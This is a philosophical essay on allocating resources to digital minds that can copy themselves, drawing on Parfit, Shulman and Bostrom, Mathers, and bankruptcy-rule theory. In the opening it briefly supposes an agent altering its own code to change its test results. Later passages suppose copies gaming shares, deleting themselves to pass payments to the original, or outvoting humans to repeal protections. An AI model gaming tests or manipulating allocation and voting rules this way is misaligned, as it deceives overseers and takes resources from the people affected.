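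The most successful redesign, the score that uses blood tests to allocate livers, also depended on the patients being human. A hospital could book an intensive care bed in an afternoon, but it couldn't easily change the results of three blood tests. An agent that could alter its own body or code might be able to change its test results as easily as a hospital could book a bed.

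## Agents that copy themselves

An equal split of the 132 units among three claimants gives Mona 44, however she alters her conversion rate. But the size of each share depends on the number of claimants. Suppose she makes nine copies of herself, each of which then lives its own life and has the same claim as anyone else. The twelve claimants now get 11 units each, so Mona and her copies hold 110 units between them, while Ben and Ana have each dropped from 44 units to 11.

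The table shows the effect under three rules. The figures are for Ben, for Ana, and for Mona together with any copies.

| Rule | One Mona | Ten Monas |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total welfare | 24, 36, 72 | 4.1, 6.1, 121.8 |
| Equal shares | 44, 44, 44 | 11, 11, 110 |
| Equal welfare | 66, 44, 22 | 26.4, 17.6, 88 |

Copying brings in more units under all three. The protections that worked against a single greedy claimant mostly fail. Nobody reaches the cap of 66 units per person. A promise that nobody has to give up more than half an equal share now guarantees Ben 5.5 units instead of 22. At an auction with equal budgets, he can afford a twelfth of everything instead of a third. He even passes the envy test, since he doesn't prefer anyone else's bundle to his own.

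Copying herself doesn't necessarily benefit Mona. Her own share also falls, from 44 units to 11, and her welfare drops from 16.2 to 8.1, so if she cares only about her own comfort, she should not copy herself. But if all ten Monas want to plant trees, together they can plant 110 instead of 44. A company that controls their accounts can collect all 110 units. And if the copies delete themselves after the agency has paid, the original Mona can keep the 110 units and reach a welfare of 25.7.

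Ben and Ana could respond by making nine copies each. There would then be 30 claimants with 4.4 units each, and each family would again have 44 in total. If a mind needs 5 units to keep running, none of the 30 would have enough.

### Numbers instead of intensity

Parfit (2004) points out in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* that giving Nozick's utility monster all of mankind's resources could produce the most happiness only if its life were millions of times as worth living as other people's. He thinks we can't imagine such a life even dimly, and so can't use it to test a moral principle.

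Parfit then describes an enormous population, Z, whose lives are barely worth living. Nobody in Z suffers, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes". Z still contains more total happiness than a smaller population of very happy people, because it has so many people. Parfit calls Z "another Utility Monster", and this one is easy to imagine because we only have to picture a dull life and suppose that a great many people live it.

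With the square-root formula, more copies can substitute exactly for a higher rate. Ten Monas sharing 110 units at a rate of 6 have a total welfare of 81, the same as one Mona with 110 units and a rate of 60. Under the utilitarian rule, a hundred Monas at the ordinary rate would get 130.9 units, the same as the single monster with a rate of 600. Under equal shares, a single Mona could never get that much, whatever her rate, but 240 Monas would.

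Parfit criticizes the principle that more total happiness is always better, even when it comes from creating extra people. Someone who believes in equal shares can reject that principle and regret that Mona made copies. But another of Parfit's arguments, the mere addition paradox, is a problem for egalitarians too.

Suppose the nine copies live on a distant island with one unit each, which nobody else could have used. Their lives are worth living, so it is hard to say that their existence makes things worse. Later the two groups make contact, and the agency shares out all 141 units equally, giving everyone 11.75. An egalitarian should welcome this, because the islanders were much worse off and gain more than the others lose. Yet many people would think the result worse than the original situation, with three people on 44 units each and no islanders. These three judgements contradict one another,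 because if adding the islanders made things no worse and sharing with them made things better, the result can't be worse than the original situation.

One possible reply is to deny that the islanders have a claim on the original 132 units, perhaps because Mona chose to create them and should provide for them herself. Several of the proposed limits on copying rely on this idea.

### Cheap minds and a basic income

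Parfit thought limited resources would prevent anyone from producing Z, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could make something like it much more feasible. They consider the term "utility monster" potentially offensive and instead use "super-beneficiaries" for beings that are superhumanly efficient at deriving wellbeing from resources. Some of the ways they describe to create such beings involve unusual pleasures or preferences, but others require only ordinary features of software.

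Software is quick to copy, and companies can keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn enough to pay for it. Population growth that would take humans centuries might take digital minds a fraction of a human lifetime. Competition could then push wages down to the cost of running a mind, which may be too little for a human to live on. Humans would need public support when the number of other claimants was growing fastest. Owners might also delete minds as soon as a better version came out. Shulman and Bostrom think a mind that dies young when it could have lived for a long time might have an especially strong claim to resources.

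Digital minds may also use less energy than humans and run faster. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. With enough hardware, each might experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

They apply this to a universal basic income, which many people have proposed as a response to unemployment caused by AI. Suppose a town distributes 20,000 units a year equally among 1,000 humans. Each human gets 20 units and needs 10 to survive. Then 9,000 digital minds arrive, each of which needs only a tenth of a unit. The equal stipend falls to 2 units, which is twenty times what a digital mind needs and a fifth of what a human needs.

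The town could instead spend its money wherever it buys the most years of life. Ten units keep either one human or a hundred digital minds alive for a year, so the digital minds come first. Once there are 200,000 of them, nothing is left for the humans.

One of two relevant objections Mathers raises in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* is that Shulman and Bostrom conflate individual and collective claims. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual that converts resources unusually well, but list fast reproduction as a way for digital minds to become one. Having many copies doesn't make any of them more efficient, so each new Mona still has a rate of 6.

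This is a fair criticism of the definition, and the difference matters a lot for resource rules, because equal shares ignore how efficient an individual is but give a group more in proportion to its size. Mathers also says that large numbers are no evidence that a group as a whole converts resources more efficiently. That is less convincing when each extra unit does a person less good than the last, because spreading 110 units over ten Monas then produces three times as much welfare as giving them all to one.

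The other objection is that equal treatment doesn't require equal stipends. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others can't claim, and few people call this unfair discrimination. If humans need more than digital minds to survive, the town can pay them more. In the example, it would spend 10,000 units on the humans' needs and 900 on the digital minds', with 9,100 left over. Compensation rules would favour the humans here, because they are now the poor converters.

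Mathers seems right about this, but the solution stops working once there are enough digital minds. With 100,000 of them, bare survival uses up the whole fund. With a million, everybody gets 18 percent of what they need. If digital minds are a hundred times cheaper to keep, it takes a hundred times as many to crowd humans out, but they may reach that number quickly if they can copy themselves. It is also uncertain how much cheaper they would be. Mathers notes that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence for their claim beyond the expected fall in hardware costs.

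### How many digital minds there might be

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds and AI, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to benefit or suffer. The median answers put the chance that somebody will create such a mind at 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 73 percent at any point.

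The participants also estimated how long after the first digital mind was created all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. For this question, they had to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040.

| Number of humans matched | Median estimate | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
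| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are much higher because a few participants expected very slow growth. One argument for fast growth is that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first digital mind will already have the hardware to run many copies. But the assumption about 2040 also pushes the estimates towards fast growth, since digital minds are probably easy to make if someone makes one that soon. Caviola and Saad also warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important were probably more common in their sample than among experts generally.

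Most participants doubted that minds with more than a thousand times human welfare capacity would account for much of the total within the first ten years. They expected something more like Parfit's monster, which is a vast population, than Nozick's, which is a single being with enormous welfare.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts AI systems that show enough of five traits, such as consistent goals, a stable personality and general intelligence, without asking whether they are conscious. He estimates demand by going through possible uses, from virtual friends to office workers, and guessing how many customers would adopt each. Separately, he estimates supply by projecting the total power of AI chips and assuming that digital minds get a small fraction of it.

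Taking the two methods together, Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. The estimates are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. For 2050, the demand method's 95 percent range goes up to 91 billion, and an optimistic version of the supply method, with 0.1 percent of computing power going to digital minds, gives 284 billion.

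If there were ten billion humans and each of these minds had a claim equal to a human's, two billion of them would reduce each human's share by a sixth, 91 billion would reduce it by about 90 percent, and 284 billion by 97 percent. Many people would deny that a virtual friend has any claim, and systems that meet Shiller's definition might feel nothing.

An agency that did recognise their claims would first have to count them, which is difficult. One model on one group of chips might act as a friend to a hundred people. Shiller counts this as a hundred minds, because he counts relationships instead of machines. He also expects a virtual friend to be active for only about six hours a week, so the agency would have to decide whether each one should get a full share.

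The method of counting also creates incentives. A company with enough hardware to run one mind at ten times human speed could instead run ten minds at human speed and collect ten shares. The agency could remove this incentive by allocating shares by hours of subjective experience. But then a mind that lived a thousand years in one calendar year would get a thousand times as much as a human.

### Rules that withstand splitting

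A milder version of Mona's trick can arise in bankruptcy. When a firm owes more than it has, a creditor may be able to get more by appearing as several creditors. For instance, de Frutos (1999) points out in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* that a bank could transfer parts of its claim to subsidiaries.

*Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) defines three standard rules, which give very different results when someone splits a claim. The proportional rule gives everyone the same fraction of their claim. Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. Constrained equal losses leaves everyone short by the same amount, except that nobody's award falls below zero. Suppose there are 150 units, Ana claims 100 and Mona claims 200. Mona can instead split her claim into two claims of 100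 under different names.

| Rule | Ana and Mona with one claim each | Ana and Mona after Mona splits hers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 75, 75 | 50, 100 |
| Proportional | 50, 100 | 50, 100 |
| Equal losses | 25, 125 | 50, 100 |

After the split there are three identical claims, so every rule awards 50 units to each. Mona ends up with 25 more units than before under equal awards, 25 fewer under equal losses, and the same amount under the proportional rule. Equal losses instead rewards merging. If two people with claims of 100 each pretend to be one creditor with a claim of 200, they get 125 between them instead of 100.

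De Frutos proves that the proportional rule is the only one under which nobody can gain by splitting or merging claims. The proof starts by dividing every claim into equal pieces. If splitting makes no difference, each creditor must get as much from the pieces as from the whole claim. Equal pieces must also receive equal amounts. Here Ana has one piece of 100 and Mona has two, so Ana must get a third of the stock and Mona two-thirds. De Frutos then extends the result to claims that don't divide into equal pieces.

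A company with many digital minds might more subtly move recorded needs from one mind to another to get more resources in total. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, identify the rules that prevent such transfers within a group, even when shares depend on several characteristics of each member.

The proportional rule also has a serious weakness, because it tempts people to exaggerate. Zumer and colleagues study creditors who have to spend money to support their claims, and who spend at least as much on each false unit as on each true one. The proportional rule reliably keeps their claims honest only if true claims cost nothing to prove and each false unit costs at least a full unit to support. A rule related to one in the Talmud allows the most leeway. It keeps creditors honest as long as each true unit costs at most 1/*N*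 of a unit to prove and each false one costs at least 1 − 1/*N* to support, where *N* is the number of claimants. Proving a true unit can cost up to a third of a unit with three claimants, but practically nothing with a million. Copying adds claimants, so it makes claims harder to keep honest even under the best rule.

De Frutos's result applies only if the smaller claims add up to the original one. Debts meet this condition, since a firm that owes a bank 200 still owes 200 after the bank divides the debt among its subsidiaries. But if Mona has a claim because she needs food or hardware, each copy needs as much as she does. If ten Monas, Ben and Ana each claim 44 units, the claims total 528, and the proportional rule gives everyone 11, the same as an equal split. The agency has to decide whether the copies are dividing Mona's old claim or bringing new ones, and it can't work that out from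 a theorem about dividing debts.

### Sharing one entitlement among the copies

The agency could treat Mona's claim like a debt, so that she and her copies have 44 units between them however many there are. Each of the ten would get 4.4, and Ben and Ana would keep their 44. Nobody could take from them by copying themselves. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule for elections, in which people who duplicate themselves share their voting power with the duplicates.

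Splitting one agent's money among its exact copies may be fair to them. If there are ten, each remembers deciding to make the others and may remember agreeing to live on a tenth of the money. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that we already hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did. They suggest that closely related copies might have collective rights and responsibilities in much the same way. The argument gets weaker as the copies become less alike, and it doesn't apply to a new mind that a company has designed from scratch.

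It also conflicts with Shulman and Bostrom's principle that a mind's origin doesn't affect its moral status. After twenty years, one of the copies might be living a life just like Ana's on a tenth of her share. Shulman and Bostrom reply that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. For example, a government might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage people from making them. Unequal treatment is much easier to accept for votes than for food, because a copy can live well with a tenth of a vote.

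### Making the creator pay

If Mona had to supply a full share for every copy, she would need to add 396 units before making nine copies, and all twelve minds would then have 44 units each. This respects equal status better than dividing one entitlement, since every mind gets the same amount and nobody loses anything. A smaller contribution isn't enough. If Mona supplied only one unit per copy, everyone would have 11.75 units, as in the case of the islanders.

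Vallentyne defends a principle of this kind for human parents in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators* (2002). On his view, the only special duty parents owe their children is to make sure the children's lives are worth living. But he also thinks parents owe it to other people to ensure that the children don't disadvantage them, for example by changing what equality requires those people to give up.

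Most egalitarians haven't applied this to families. Olsaretti (2017), in *Children as negative externalities?*, observes that they usually assume, without argument, that parents and non-parents should share the costs of children. The opposing view is that parents should pay the full cost because they chose to have children. Someone who wants to charge Mona in full but share the cost of Ana's baby needs to explain the difference. The obvious explanation is speed and numbers, since a society can absorb Ana's baby much more easily than a thousand copies of Mona within a week. In that case, the rule should depend on how fast someone reproduces, not on whether their offspring are digital.

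So far, the copies have produced nothing. If each could add 44 units to the stock by working, Ben and Ana would lose nothing and Mona could borrow the money for the bond. But if wages fell to the cost of running a mind, as Shulman and Bostrom think possible, the copies would have nothing left to repay the loan, and only people who were already rich could afford to make them.

### Limiting the number of copies

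A reproduction quota limits the number of claimants. It doesn't reduce any existing mind's share, and copies that are never made can't be treated unequally. Bostrom and Shulman think a universal basic income would soon require limits on digital reproduction, but would raise the question for humans only in the very long run.

A quota restricts a freedom that many people regard as basic. Shulman and Bostrom defend it the same way they defend bonds, by asking what we would accept for humans who could reproduce as quickly as software. A law that allowed everybody two descendants a decade would hardly affect most humans, and it would pass this test more clearly than a ban that applied only to software.

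Enforcing a quota is the harder part, because anyone with suitable hardware could make copies in private. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would have to be able to inspect privately owned computers. They suggest a digital inspector could look through everything, report only crimes, and then discard its memories. Some illegal copies would still go undetected. As with agents built to be needy, refusing them a share would punish the copies for what their maker did, but giving them one would reward the maker unless the agency could recover the cost.

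### Reserving a share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom also consider giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent. A utilitarian should think this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that humans may do more than 90 percent as well under this split as they would if they kept everything, because an economy full of digital minds could be so rich.

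The second figure is doubtful. With the square-root formula, someone who has 0.01 percent of a stock gets only 1 percent of the welfare they would get from all of it. They could get 90 percent only if welfare almost stopped rising once people were rich. Mathers presumes that Shulman and Bostrom have this in mind, but notes that they don't say so. He also notes that Bostrom had earlier suggested that people might find expensive new ways to live much better. The size of the economy also matters a great deal. Ben and Ana would share 0.013 of a unit today, and would get their 44 units each only if the stock grew to 880,000 units.

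Whether the reserved share unfairly favours humans depends on the total population. With ten billion humans, a reserved share of 0.01 percent gives each human less than an equal share until the total population reaches 100 trillion. Below that point, humans have a stronger complaint than digital minds do. Above it, a human would get more than a digital mind with the same abilities and experiences, solely for being human. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether such a privilege would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, but they also compare it to supporting minorities with expensive needs, such as elderly and disabled people.

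That comparison supports giving humans more than digital minds if humans need more to live, which is Mathers's point about stipends. It doesn't support any particular percentage, and a digital mind whose needs cost as much would have the same claim.

A reserved share, a quota or a limit on each family's entitlement also needs political protection, because ten Monas have ten of the twelve votes and could repeal any of them. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society will have to either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote in its present form. Shulman and Bostrom also mention the possibility of creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep the arrangement. Those minds would genuinely agree to it, but only because somebody had designed them to, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that engineered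 consent is not a reliable safeguard.
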